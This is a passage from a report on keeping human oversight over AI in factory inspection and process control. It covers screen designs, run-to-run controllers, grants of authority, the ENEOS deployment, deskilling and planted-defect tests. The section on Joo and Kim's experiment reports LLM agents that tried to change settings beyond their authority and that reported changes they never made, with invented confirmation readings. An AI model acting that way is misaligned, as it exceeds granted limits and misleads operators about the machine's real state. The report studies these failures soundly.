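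A larger experiment with 260 people and nine cases produced a similar result. When the AI was wrong, people who judged before seeing its ratings gave initial ratings closer to the evidence than the other group did. But judging first made little difference to final decisions. After seeing the AI's ratings, 31.3% of those who had judged first were right in all three cases where the AI had erred, compared with 29.5% of the other group.

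A plant would therefore benefit most from using the inspector's initial verdict. If the inspector rejects a part before seeing that the AI passed it, the software could hold the part instead of asking the inspector to reconsider. Judging first also keeps the inspector's errors more independent of the AI's, and the "either may reject" rule depends on that independence to work well. Agudo and colleagues propose a similar arrangement in which a person judges first, the AI gives a second opinion, and another person or a committee settles disagreements.

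The results may not transfer directly to inspection. The participants were laypeople weighing testimony, and they could not settle a case by looking more closely, as an inspector can with a scratch. Many inspectors also have no "medium" option. The AI was wrong in a third of cases, far more often than a good inspection model, and nobody judged more than nine cases. However, Agudo and colleagues describe some evidence from another task, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people identified the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a meal. People who judged before seeing the AI's answer did better when the AI was wrong and followed it less often, but it still influenced them somewhat.

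Asking people for their own judgement first can also make them too reluctant to accept good advice. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers answered before seeing recommendations from an AI that was right 85% of the time. Every worker improved after seeing the recommendations, but only 24.7% matched or beat the AI's accuracy. That share fell to 18.5% when a human resources specialist could see how much the workers relied on the AI. A factory dashboard that shows managers how often each inspector accepts the AI's verdict could have a similar effect.

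Hiding the AI's output also slows inspectors down, because they have to search without a highlight. In the chocolate experiment with fractures, boxes reduced the average decision time from 3.4 to 2.2 seconds. Losing this saving on 100,000 parts would add about 33 hours of work, plus the time for any second look. Asking for a judgement first only on uncertain items or a random sample would add much less time.

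### Confidence displays and enforced pauses

The Siemens quality score was a kind of confidence display, yet workers who saw only the score still did worse than the AI. Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Engaging with AI* (2025) compared several screen designs for high-stakes decisions outside industry. Visual explanations brought a slight improvement that was not statistically significant. People who had to answer reflective questions about the AI's advice still tended to follow it when it was wrong. Showing the AI's confidence helped people follow the advice when it was right and rely on it less when it was wrong. But *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), an overview of research on human oversight, concludes that confidence numbers do not reliably improve people's reliance on AI and can make over-reliance worse.

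Displaying the AI's confidence can help inspectors catch errors only if that confidence is lower when the AI is wrong. The steel-surface model described earlier would have suited such a display, because both of its errors were among its least confident verdicts. But if a model classifies a casting with an unfamiliar crack as sound with 99.9% confidence, displaying that number will discourage the inspector from looking.

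A screen can show the AI's two most likely answers instead of a single verdict, as in the wafer system. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this on 122 items on which the AI had low confidence. The AI was right on 46 and wrong on 76. Seeing two answers made people much more accurate on the items the AI got right, but not meaningfully more accurate on those it got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the AI's answers. In a factory, a screen could have inspectors check whether each pin of a component has enough solder before showing them a verdict on the whole board.

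Enforced pauses lock the "approve" and "reject" buttons for a few seconds. No published study seems to have measured whether this helps industrial inspectors, but the minimum time it adds is easy to calculate. In the earlier example of a plant that makes 100,000 parts, a three-second pause on every part would add 83 hours. Pausing only on the 2,465 parts that the machine rejected would add about two hours, but wouldn't help inspectors catch defects that the machine passed.

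The eye-tracking results give reason to doubt that extra time alone would help. In the fractures experiment, people spent about as long on each picture with a misplaced box (2.9 seconds) as with no box (3.1 seconds). But with the misplaced box, they searched the rest of the mould for a second less because they spent some of that time looking at the empty box. People could spend an enforced pause the same way. A pause might work better if the screen removed the highlight during it, but that is also untested.

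### Has anyone repeated the factory experiment?

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated the Siemens comparison with working industrial inspectors. *Not All Visual Explanations Work Alike* (Kölmel and Deml, 2026), a conference poster presented in April 2026, covers how focal and global visual explanations affect visual inspection. *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection* provides recent data from an appliance line, but the project compared the whole AI station with the previous way of working, not one screen with another. Its defect model was only about 85% accurate, mostly because of false alarms on white appliances, so what operators see when it raises an alarm matters a good deal.

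A plant could test its own screens by repeating the Siemens comparison with its own parts and adding pictures in which the highlight marks the wrong place. The Siemens experiment needed only 200 pictures of boards in known condition and at most 35 minutes from each worker.

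## Who decides when AI proposes a change to machine settings?

A wrong machine setting affects every part made until someone corrects it, whereas a wrong inspection verdict usually affects only one part. Suppose a moulding machine makes 600 parts an hour and the plant measures a sample every two hours. A change that raises the defect rate from 0.5% to 5% can produce 54 extra defective parts before the next measurement (1,200 × 4.5%).

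In slow processes, it is also hard to connect a change with its result. *Narrow and Deep* (Joo and Kim, 2026) describes a plant that supplies dry air to a test chamber. Warming the supply air by one degree warms the chamber by only 0.15 to 0.2 °C, and roughly two thirds of that rise takes about three hours. An operator who sees no effect after ten minutes and turns the setting up again will overshoot.

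### Deming's funnel

The statistician W. Edwards Deming used a funnel to demonstrate how well-meant corrections can make a process worse. Marbles dropped through the funnel onto a paper target scatter around the target even if the funnel never moves. In *Tampering effects and diagnosis*, Pyzdek quotes the four rules for aiming that Deming compared. If the process is stable, the best rule is to leave the funnel alone. A more tempting rule is to move it after every drop by the full distance of the last miss, in the opposite direction, but this doubles the variance.

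The reason is simple. Suppose random errors with variance σ² make the first part too large by *e*₁. The operator lowers the setting by *e*₁, although the setting was correct. The second part has its own random error, *e*₂, so it misses the target by *e*₂ − *e*₁. Each later part likewise combines its own error with the reverse of the previous one. The errors are independent, so their variances add up:

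σ² + σ² = 2σ²

If the specification limits lie three standard deviations from the target and the errors follow a normal distribution, 27 parts in 10,000 fall outside the limits when nobody adjusts the machine, compared with 339 when the machine is fully corrected after every part.

Deming called this tampering, and the Deming Institute lists adjusting a process whenever a result is out of range as a common example. Replacing the operator with software does not prevent it. Pyzdek notes that some automatic equipment measures the last part and makes this correction, and that nobody may notice because the output still looks stable.

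Leaving the machine alone is best only if the process is stable. Macgregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, replied that processes in continuous industries such as chemicals are not often stable, and that active control had worked very well there for decades. Tools wear and raw materials vary, so a plant that never adjusts anything will drift from its target.

One measurement cannot show whether a deviation is random or the start of a real shift. A controller can wait for stronger evidence before acting. *A Bivariate Dead Band Process Adjustment Policy* (2019), for example, describes a rule that changes the settings only when the estimated deviation crosses a limit. A controller can also respond to every measurement but correct only part of the deviation.

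### A run-to-run controller

Chip makers use the partial correction widely, in run-to-run controllers that update settings between batches. The most common type smooths its estimates with an exponentially weighted moving average, according to Wang and He, in *EWMA Run-to-Run Controllers with Gain Updating*. It models the output *y* as an offset *a* plus *b* times the setting *x*:

*y* = *a* + *bx*

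Slides by the equipment maker Onto Innovation, *Practical Approaches to Photolithography R2R* (2017), give an example from chip printing, where the width of a printed line equals a slope times the exposure dose plus an offset. Engineers usually measure *b* beforehand and keep it fixed. After each batch, the controller updates only the offset, giving weight *w* to the new measurement:

new *a* = (1 − *w*) × old *a* + *w* × (*y* − *bx*)

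It then solves for the setting that should bring the output to the target *T*:

next *x* = (*T* − new *a*) / *b*

With a target of 100, *b* = 2, *w* = 0.3, a setting of 50 and an estimated offset of 0, the predicted output is 2 × 50 + 0 = 100. The batch measures 104, which implies an offset of 104 − 2 × 50 = 4. The new estimate is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.2, and the next setting is (100 − 1.2) / 2 = 49.4.

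Whether 49.4 is an improvement depends on why the batch measured 104:

| Batch | Setting after a lasting shift of 4 | Average output | Setting after a one-off error of 4 | Average output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 104 | 50 | 104 |
| 2 | 49.4 | 102.8 | 49.4 | 98.8 |
| 3 | 48.98 | 101.96 | 49.58 | 99.16 |
| 4 | 48.69 | 101.37 | 49.71 | 99.41 |

*Apart from the first measurement, the table leaves out random errors.*

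The deviation caused by a lasting shift shrinks by 30% with each batch. After a one-off error, the controller pushes the output 1.2 below the target and then gradually returns it. A full correction would have removed the lasting shift at once, but it would have put the batch after a one-off error at 96.

The choice of *w* is a compromise between these cases. In a stable process, the controller multiplies the variance by 2 / (2 − *w*), which is Deming's doubling at *w* = 1 and an 18% increase at *w* = 0.3. If tool wear makes the output drift by 0.5 per batch, the controller's output settles 0.5 / *w* away from the target, or about 1.7 at *w* = 0.3. Without adjustment, the output would be 20 away after 40 batches.

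Engineers can also calculate how wrong the model can be before the controller becomes unstable. With these numbers, the output still settles on the target if the true effect of the setting is between 0 and about 13 instead of the assumed 2. If a higher setting lowered the output, every correction would increase the deviation.

A faulty gauge is harder to guard against. If it starts to read 4 units too high, the controller lowers the setting until the display shows 100 and the true output is 96. Every part is then off target, but the control screen shows no error. Semiconductor Digest's trade article *Productivity & Yield* therefore recommends software that identifies faulty measurements before they reach the controller.

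### What learned models change

An operator can check the run-to-run controller's proposal with a calculator and can see why it lowers the setting when the output was too high. A learned model may combine dozens of measurements and change several settings together, with no short formula for the operator to check.

Yan, Abdulkadir and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Actionable World Models for Industrial Process Control*, trained a world model for injection moulding. A sensor in the mould records the pressure throughout each cycle. The model compares the resulting curve with one from a good cycle and estimates which differences in machine settings, such as holding pressure or injection speed, would explain the deviation. For example, it may attribute an overly high peak to excess holding pressure.

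But a dirty sensor can produce a similar curve. The right response is then to clean the sensor, and lowering the pressure would disturb a process that was working well. Yan and colleagues therefore rule out fully automatic control in their setting and present the output as an aid for technicians looking for the cause. The model can only express a fault as a change in machine settings, while a technician can recognize other causes, such as the dirty sensor.

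Reinforcement learning goes further. The software tries out actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and learns which actions bring the most reward over time. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes its use on the heating network of a research factory in Germany. The reward combines energy and maintenance costs with penalties for wrong temperatures and for switching equipment on too often. Every 180 seconds, the software decides which heat generators run and whether to charge or discharge a heat store.

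Such a system may do something that looks wasteful because it pays off later, such as producing more heat than the factory needs when electricity prices make this worthwhile. The operator would have to know the expected prices and demand to judge the decision. Lademann and colleagues warn that even a well-performing system can behave so differently from the familiar rules that operators are less willing to accept it.

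Those operators would have some reason for doubt. The system ran stably in the real factory, but its results were much worse than in simulation. Over two days, the simulator's totals differed from the measured ones by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Industrial equipment also ages and changes, so an initially accurate simulator can become misleading.

### Four grants of authority

A plant can give the software four levels of authority over a setting. The table suggests what each level requires.

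| | Recommend only | Apply after approval | Apply within fixed limits and report | Apply freely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the change | The operator enters it by hand | The software, once the operator agrees | The software | The software |
| Operator's information | Old and proposed setting, the reason, the expected effect | The same, plus the time at which the proposal expires | A log of every change, and a warning near a limit | Process data and alarms |
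| Operator's time | As long as the process allows | Enough to check before the proposal expires | None before a change, but enough to stop a series of them | None before a change |
| Limits on size and rate | The operator's usual limits | The usual limits, checked again when the change takes effect | Allowed range, largest step, total change and waiting time | Only those built into the machine and its safety systems |
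| Return to manual control | The operator ignores the advice | The operator stops approving | Automatic at a limit or after bad data, and whenever the operator chooses | A safety system or the operator intervenes |
| Who may widen the limits | Process engineer | Process engineer | Process engineer, with agreement from quality and production | Nobody needs to, so management must decide whether to grant this level at all |

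Recommending is the safest level for a new system, because a bad proposal does nothing until a person acts on it. It also lets the plant check the proposals against what experienced operators did. Approval saves the operator from entering numbers, but it makes accepting a proposal much easier than examining it, which encourages complacency.

With fixed limits, the engineer decides in advance which changes are harmless enough to make without review, and the operator handles the rest. Suppose the plant allows the run-to-run controller above to move its setting by at most 0.5 per batch and by at most 1 in total before someone reviews it. The controller's first proposal, a cut of 0.6, exceeds the per-batch limit, so the software cuts the setting by 0.5 instead.

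The limit on total change does more to prevent harm, because small steps can add up to a large change. If a gauge reads 4 too high, the unrestricted controller would eventually lower the true output to 96. With the limit, the setting stops at 49 and the true output at 98. The limit also leaves half of a genuine shift of 4 uncorrected. When the setting reaches the limit, the software has to call the operator, who can measure a part with another gauge to find out whether the process or the gauge is at fault.

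The right limits also depend on the product. In Manufacturing Today's *The human in the loop is not a governance model*, Leonor Marques of the software company Critical Manufacturing argues that software must take into account what the plant is making. According to the article, a change that improves one product may push another outside its specification. *ADMITBench* (2026), a framework for testing AI advice in industrial plants, similarly checks whether an action is acceptable given the evidence, the plant's physical state and the authority granted to the AI. A pass applies only to one action under one version of the plant's rules, and does not establish that the AI or the plant is safe. Passing a test on one product is therefore not enough reason for an engineer to widen the limits for a whole machine.

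Letting the AI change settings freely is hard to justify unless mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, as with the brightness of an inspection lamp. Even then, setting a maximum and a minimum takes almost no effort.

### A language model behind a guard

Joo and Kim tested the third level of authority with AI agents built on large language models. In 14 live runs, an agent had to bring the chamber's temperature or the dew point of the air leaving it into a target range. The agent could not write directly to the controller, and separate software checked every command against a list of allowed settings, a permitted range, a maximum step, hourly and total limits, and a waiting time. The software also checked whether a person had recently changed anything, to prevent the agent and an operator from both correcting the same deviation.

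The agents reached the target in 12 of the 14 runs, but the guard rejected 25 of their 61 commands. Fifteen of the rejected commands tried to change a setting that was off limits to the agent in that run, 9 exceeded the limit on total change, and 1 was too large a step. Some rejections were to be expected, because the agents knew the goal but learned the limits only from the rejections. In 11 cases, the agent tried to change the chilled-water temperature. This was outside its authority but technically plausible, since the plant's documentation recommends adjusting that temperature together with the supply air.

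The agents' reports were less reliable than their control of the machine. In at least 4 of the 14 runs, agents reported changes they had never made. One agent issued no command for 3 hours and 10 minutes but reported five changes, four of them with invented confirmation readings. When it found that the setting had not moved, it attributed this to the plant. An operator who relied on those messages would have been misled about the machine's settings. For "apply and report" to work, the report has to come from the control system's log, not the AI's own account.

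### When approval cannot keep up

A person can approve changes properly only if checking each one takes less time than the interval between changes. The heating controller in the German research factory makes 20 decisions an hour. If an operator needed two minutes to check each decision, one controller would require 40 minutes of checking every hour, and two would require 80. With two controllers, the operator would have to let proposals wait or approve some without checking them.

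If the output drifts by 0.5 per batch and a proposed correction waits for six batches, the deviation grows by another 3 before the correction is made. By then the proposal is also based on old measurements, so it may no longer be the right change. Proposals therefore need an expiry time.

Manufacturing Today describes a factory where the AI builds up a long queue of proposals overnight, and it calls the person who must clear them in the morning an "administrative delay". The article proposes removing approval for one type of decision at a time, once the software has performed well on it, and restoring approval automatically when data quality or production conditions change. Most of the people it quotes work for companies that sell such software, and it offers no measurements. But simple arithmetic supports its basic point. When proposals arrive faster than a person can check them, the approval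 step adds delay and records checks that were barely carried out.

Security agencies are more cautious. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), voluntary guidance that the US agency wrote with eight others, recommends limiting active control by AI without a human in the loop. It warns that problems can escalate before operators notice them. The guidance was written with power stations and water plants in mind, where a mistake can endanger the public.

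A plant can combine human approval with supervision of an AI that changes settings itself. CISA suggests using safety thresholds or readings from other sensors to trigger human intervention, which does not require a person to approve every change. A plant could let its controller make small corrections every few minutes and still require approval for a large one, or for the first run of a new product. If a process can become dangerous within seconds, neither approval nor supervision is fast enough, and an automatic safety system has to act.

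### Fallback and rollback

Stopping the AI is only safe if something else can take over. The German factory kept its older rule-based controller, which takes over whenever the temperature in the middle of a buffer tank leaves a fixed range (45 to 85 °C during production). The AI resumes control once the temperature is back within limits. This keeps the heating running, but a plant should also count how often control switches, because frequent switching could mean that the AI no longer suits the equipment.

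A temperature limit only catches errors that show up in the temperature. Other reasons to fall back include a missing measurement, conflicting readings from two gauges, and a rise in defects at final inspection. CISA recommends setting such performance and safety thresholds in advance. It also advises companies to negotiate control over when AI features are switched off, instead of leaving this to the vendor.

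Rollback, which means restoring an earlier setting, can introduce new errors if the operator goes back too far. Suppose a tool has worn for 40 batches and the controller has correctly lowered its setting from 50 to about 41 to compensate. If the software then fails and an operator restores the original 50, the output jumps to about 120. The safer choice is usually the last setting that produced good parts, which the plant can find only if it logs settings and measurements together. Rollback does not fix parts made between the failure and the rollback, so the plant has to hold and inspect them separately.

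### A distillation column and two steelworks

The best-documented deployment is at an ENEOS Materials chemical plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, which makes butadiene for synthetic rubber. Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* reports that operators of one distillation column used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes. They had to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible, which conventional control had not managed.

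ENEOS and the automation company Yokogawa trained a reinforcement learning system on a simulator. For six months, it only recommended settings, and operators manually entered the ones they accepted. At one recommendation every 15 minutes, the system would have made more than 17,000. People could realistically review recommendations at that pace, but not if the controller acted every few seconds.

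The company then let the software change the valves itself, within rule-based limits. In early 2022 it ran for 35 days without a manual takeover or a product outside specification. Over the following year, it used about 40% less steam than manual control, despite seasonal temperature differences of around 40 °C. By 2026 it had been in routine use for more than four years.

These are the companies' own figures, and Yokogawa sponsored the article. ENEOS deliberately chose a task that conventional control had failed to automate, so savings elsewhere could be much smaller. Still, four years of operation is far longer than any of the experiments on human oversight described earlier, and the comparison with operators clearly favours the software.

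Operators could stop the AI at any time and return to normal control, and the plant's alarms and automatic shutdowns stayed active. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the plant's staff recalls that during the 35 days, operators phoned several times to ask whether it was OK to stop the AI. It was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of, which made them nervous. They apparently did not feel free to stop it without asking, even though they had the right to. A written rule that nobody needs permission to stop the AI would have helped, and so would a list of conditions under which to stop it.

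Staff now describe the system's reliability as "100%" and say that operators feel comfortable with it. The system's record may justify that confidence, but people who had stopped checking would likely feel it too. Returning to manual control after four years would require operators who can still balance the two valves by hand.

At Nanjing Steel, AI software advises the staff, who intervene themselves, according to a Chinese-language news report by 朱 (2026), *活力中国调研行丨AI助力炼钢提“智”增“绿”*. The software predicts furnace temperatures for the next two hours with more than 90% accuracy and raises a warning when something is abnormal. The company credits it with raising the share of top-grade molten iron by more than ten percentage points.

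At Baogang, in Inner Mongolia, AI controls the oxygen supply and the position of the lance that blows oxygen into a converter, the vessel that turns molten iron into steel. The aim is to finish each batch with the right carbon content and temperature. Baotou News' *在包头，AI可以炼钢了！你敢信？* (2026) reports that more than 92% of batches meet both targets and that costs per tonne have fallen by 1.5%. It does not give the earlier success rate, so the improvement in accuracy is unknown.

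It is also unclear how much authority the Baogang system has. Xinhua's *Economic Watch* (2026) calls it "fully closed-loop", which suggests that it acts without approval. But a steelworker quoted by Baotou News speaks of "AI-assisted operation", and the article describes the system as helping operators make better steel, without mentioning what they can overrule or when control returns to them. A plant that wanted to copy the system would need to know both, and how far the AI may move the lance.

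## How does a factory keep its inspectors able to overrule AI?

An inspector who can correct the AI in its first week may be unable to a year later. By then the inspector has had less practice, has seen the AI give thousands of correct verdicts, and may have adopted the AI's standard for an acceptable part. The job description still gives the inspector the right to overrule the AI, but the plant has to maintain the skill, time and backing needed to use it.

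### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge (1983) argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automation takes away the practice a person needs in order to take over from it. An experienced process operator moves the output smoothly to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing back and forth around the target. This skill fades without use, so an expert who has spent years watching an automatic controller may control the process like a beginner. Operators also usually have to take over when something has gone wrong and the process needs unusual actions.

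Knowledge also fades when people rarely use it. They learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching cannot replace. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations could not be expected to have. The most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because people so rarely have to step in.

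The argument fits adjusting machine settings better than it fits inspection. An inspector only has to find a flaw and remember how large it is allowed to be, not stabilize anything. Measurements are needed to show whether those abilities also fade.

### After the AI is switched off

No published study seems to have measured inspectors' unaided detection rate before and after a factory introduced AI. The nearest evidence comes from online experiments, paid image labelling and medicine.

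Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, asked people to classify simulated tissue samples by whether they had more dark or light cells. A fictitious AI gave good advice except on one kind of sample, with a 40/60 split, which it always labelled wrongly. In one experiment with 199 people, the group with the AI misclassified 35% of these samples, while the group without it misclassified 6%. After the researchers withdrew the AI, its former users still got 18% wrong, compared with 5% for the other group.

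In a further experiment with 197 people, the error rate fell only from 37% to 33% when participants lost access to the AI. Practising without the AI first did not protect people either. In the group that did so, the error rate on these samples rose from 7% to 37% once they started using the AI. About 81% of all participants noticed that the AI made mistakes.

These participants were laypeople who had learned an invented task minutes earlier, so they may have learned what counted as diseased from the AI's labels. An inspector with years of experience has a firmer standard. Still, inspectors working with an AI that always passes a certain kind of porosity could gradually come to see it as acceptable. They would then miss the same defects as the AI, so their check would add little.

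The study closest to paid inspection is *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (Xu, Lien and Höllerer, 2023). For two to three weeks, 78 professional annotators marked every face in a set of videos so that software could blur the faces. One third worked by hand. Another third corrected a "restrained" AI that marked only faces it detected with high confidence, and the rest corrected a "zealous" AI that also marked low-confidence detections. Then all three groups worked by hand.

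People who had used the restrained AI were now slower than both other groups, mainly because of the novices. Its veteran users also found a smaller share of faces than veterans who had used the zealous AI. Xu and colleagues suspect that these veterans had come to accept the restrained AI's missed faces as good enough. The two AIs used different tracking software, which could explain some of the difference. After weeks of assistance, former users of the zealous AI were still as fast as people who had never had AI.

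The best-known evidence of skill loss comes from colonoscopy, where software marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) 28.4% of the time in the three months before AI was introduced and 22.4% of the time in the three months after.

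Critics have offered other explanations. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) lists several published objections, including differences between patients in the two periods and a lack of data on how long doctors spent looking. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain (2025) notes that colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may simply have been busier.

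Lack of practice is also an unlikely cause. The centres switched the AI on or off depending on the date, and the doctors did 47% of their later examinations without it. If the AI caused the decline, it probably changed how the doctors searched.

A newer trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after AI use. Experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% after its removal. For inexperienced doctors, the share rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, but the difference between before and after disappeared once the researchers adjusted for patients and other factors. The result for inexperienced doctors is less certain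 because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations after AI was removed.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, found direct evidence of skill loss after clinical AI use in only one study, the Polish one. A plant therefore has no good estimate of how fast its inspectors will get worse at spotting defects, or whether they will at all. Based on the experiments, it has more reason to worry that inspectors will adopt the AI's standards, which can happen within an hour.

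### Planted defects

Airports have a routine that factories could copy. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the picture of a real bag. The software records whether the screener reports it and gives the screener feedback. Under EU rules, screeners at many airports who find too few of these images must retrain and pass a test before they return to work. Screeners at the airport in the study found 88% of the inserted images.

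To test whether an inspector can overrule the AI, the software could add a picture of a known defective part to the inspector's queue and show it with the wrong verdict, "pass". The verdict has to be wrong because otherwise an inspector who always agrees with the AI would get a perfect score. The factory should also include sound parts marked "reject", or inspectors could score well by rejecting everything. Real parts test more than pictures do because an inspector can tilt or touch them, but somebody has to account for every test part before the batch ships.

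Bainbridge warned against artificially raising the rate of computer failure, because operators would stop trusting the system. Telling the inspector straight after each test that the error was planted should reduce this loss of trust. The life-support experiment described earlier is also reassuring, because students who saw the aid fail at the start kept checking thoroughly even after their trust recovered.

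Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, tested whether planted targets also improve detection of real ones. Students searched for rare letters among similar shapes. In one experiment, the researchers planted one target letter often and another seldom. Detection of real targets rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for the frequently planted letter, but only from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, which was not significant. In another experiment, detection of a letter that was never planted did not improve. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the letter planted most often, which may explain these results.

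A factory that plants only scratches may train its inspectors to look for scratches. It should plant many kinds of defect, especially the ones the AI is most likely to miss.

The planted defects also have to look real. In the airport study, 51 screeners judged 34% of the test images to be badly inserted or unrealistic, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for objects projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for objects projected onto bags. Screeners who recognize the editing can score well without being good at finding weapons. Factories can avoid much of this problem by using unedited pictures of past defects from the same camera.

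Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system compared with those that had not, and screeners found the work more engaging. There seems to be no comparable study of factory inspectors working with AI, and the benefit there would probably be smaller because defects would still be rare. On the line where the machine misses one defect per 4,000 items, planting ten in every 4,000 would give the inspector about one an hour. Defects would then make up only about 0.3% of items, while real targets alone made up at least 10% in the student experiments. At that rate, planted defects can measure an inspector's attention but may do little to restore it. Raising the share to even 2% would take about 80 planted defects per 4,000 items.

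Measuring an inspector's catch rate also takes time. If an inspector catches 40 of 50 planted errors, the estimated rate is 80%, with a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points. At ten planted errors a shift, reaching 50 takes a week, and that is enough to detect a large drop in the rate but not a slight one.

### Practice without the AI

Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them a simulator if that was impractical. For inspection, the software could hide its output for half an hour while still running in the background. The plant would hold any part that either the inspector or the AI rejected, so the practice would not let more defects through.

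Half an hour of ordinary production gives an inspector little practice at finding defects. At ten seconds per part, the inspector sees 180 parts, and if 0.5% are defective, that is only about one. A set of 100 pictures that includes 20 known defects would take about 17 minutes and give far more practice. The results would also show whether the inspector has started to miss the same defects as the AI.

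No study found for this report tests whether such sessions preserve inspectors' skill. The Polish doctors' results fell even though they had plenty of unaided work, so practice alone may not be enough. The plant also pays for practice now but benefits only when the AI fails. *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) presents an economic model in which a profit-maximizing firm decides how much to keep workers engaged. In the model, how easily workers can change jobs affects how much engagement the firm provides and to whom.

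### Breaks, rotation and time

The evidence for breaks is old. A report from the MRC CBU, a psychology research unit in Cambridge, describes a 1959 study by Colquhoun in which a short break helped people on a task resembling industrial inspection. It also mentions a 1959 study by Bakan in which people missed fewer signals when an extra job kept them attentive. In the flight simulation described earlier, though, people with other tasks were worse at noticing the automation's failures. A second job that requires inspectors to look away from the parts could easily do harm.

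Rotating inspectors between stations limits the time each spends on a dull task, but it also gives them less practice at each station. An inspector who works at a station one week in four gets a quarter as much experience with its AI's mistakes as one who works there every week. No study found for this report measures whether rotation makes people better at overruling AI.

Time per item is easier to plan. Suppose an ordinary check takes ten seconds and one item in five needs another 30 seconds under a magnifier. The average is 16 seconds, so an inspector can handle 225 items an hour. If the plant plans for 360, the inspector has to skip most of the second looks, which are the checks most likely to end with the inspector overruling the AI. The Polish result may be an example, if a higher workload explains the doctors' lower detection. Nobody appears to have tested different time allowances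 for inspectors who review AI verdicts.

### Permission to disagree

Overruling the AI on one verdict rejects only one part, so if the same solder joint is bad on three boards in a row, the inspector also needs the power to hold the batch or stop the line. A factory could make it a rule that after three identical defects, the inspector stops the line without asking anyone, and a supervisor decides when to restart it. Without such a rule, inspectors may hesitate to act, as the ENEOS operators did.

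*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) warns that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. Giving people the authority to stop a process can also lead to needless interventions. Bainbridge knew of a plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. No study found for this report compares AI inspection stations with and without this authority.

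Production targets can discourage inspectors from overruling the AI even when the rules allow it. If a manager counts only parts shipped per hour, every rejected part makes the inspector look worse. Counting how many overrules turned out to be wrong is also misleading. At the earlier costs of 200 euros for an escape and 10 for a false reject, passing a part with a 10% chance of being defective costs 20 euros on average, while rejecting it costs 9. The inspector should reject it, even though nine out of ten such parts are sound and rejecting them would be counted as wrong.

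It would be fairer to judge inspectors on how well they catch planted errors and on the total cost of their decisions, and to leave time spent on second looks out of their output figures. The evidence for this is indirect. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, workers used good AI advice less when an evaluator could see how much they relied on it. Xu and colleagues noticed that their veteran annotators, who earned a flat hourly rate, worked more slowly than novices, perhaps because they knew what pace was acceptable.

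### Reading the overrule rate

Most plants can easily count how often inspectors overrule the AI and how long their reviews take. The numbers are hard to interpret because fewer corrections or faster reviews may mean that the AI has improved or that the inspectors have stopped checking. In O'Connell's *The Human Role In An AI-Dominated Pharma Landscape* (2026), the consultant Brice Dreamer advises managers to investigate if the correction rate drops to zero or review time suddenly falls.

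If the AI is wrong on a share *e* of items and the inspector corrects a share *c* of those errors, the overrule rate is *e* × *c*, leaving aside mistaken overrules. The same fall can therefore have opposite causes:

| | AI verdicts that are wrong | Errors the inspector corrects | Overrule rate | Errors that remain | Planted errors caught, of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 2% | 80% | 1.6% | 0.4% | about 40 |
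| June, better AI | 0.5% | 80% | 0.4% | 0.1% | about 40 |
| June, inattentive inspector | 2% | 20% | 0.4% | 1.6% | about 10 |

The overrule rate is the same in both versions of June, but one has 16 times as many remaining errors. The factory can tell the two apart only by using the planted errors, because it knows how many of those there were.

Xu and colleagues had the same difficulty. They caught one veteran who submitted most of the low-quality work, but could not tell whether others were satisfied with the AI's boxes or just not trying to improve them. The researchers had verified answers to check the work against, which a plant normally lacks.

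The unaided sessions help to explain why an inspector misses many planted errors. An inspector who finds those defects when the AI is hidden is relying on it too much, and a different review screen or workload may help. If the inspector misses them both with and without the AI, they need training on what counts as a defect.

*On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts checklists with tests in which overseers monitor an AI for a set time while researchers record whether the overseers notice and correct its errors. Such tests provide real evidence, but they require people who know how to run experiments. A factory could get much of this data by planting defects.

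### An error that no single case revealed

Planted errors test whether an inspector can spot a wrong verdict, but some errors look reasonable when reviewed one at a time. Compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari gives an example from a European medicine maker in *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* (Pharmaceutical Online, November 2026).

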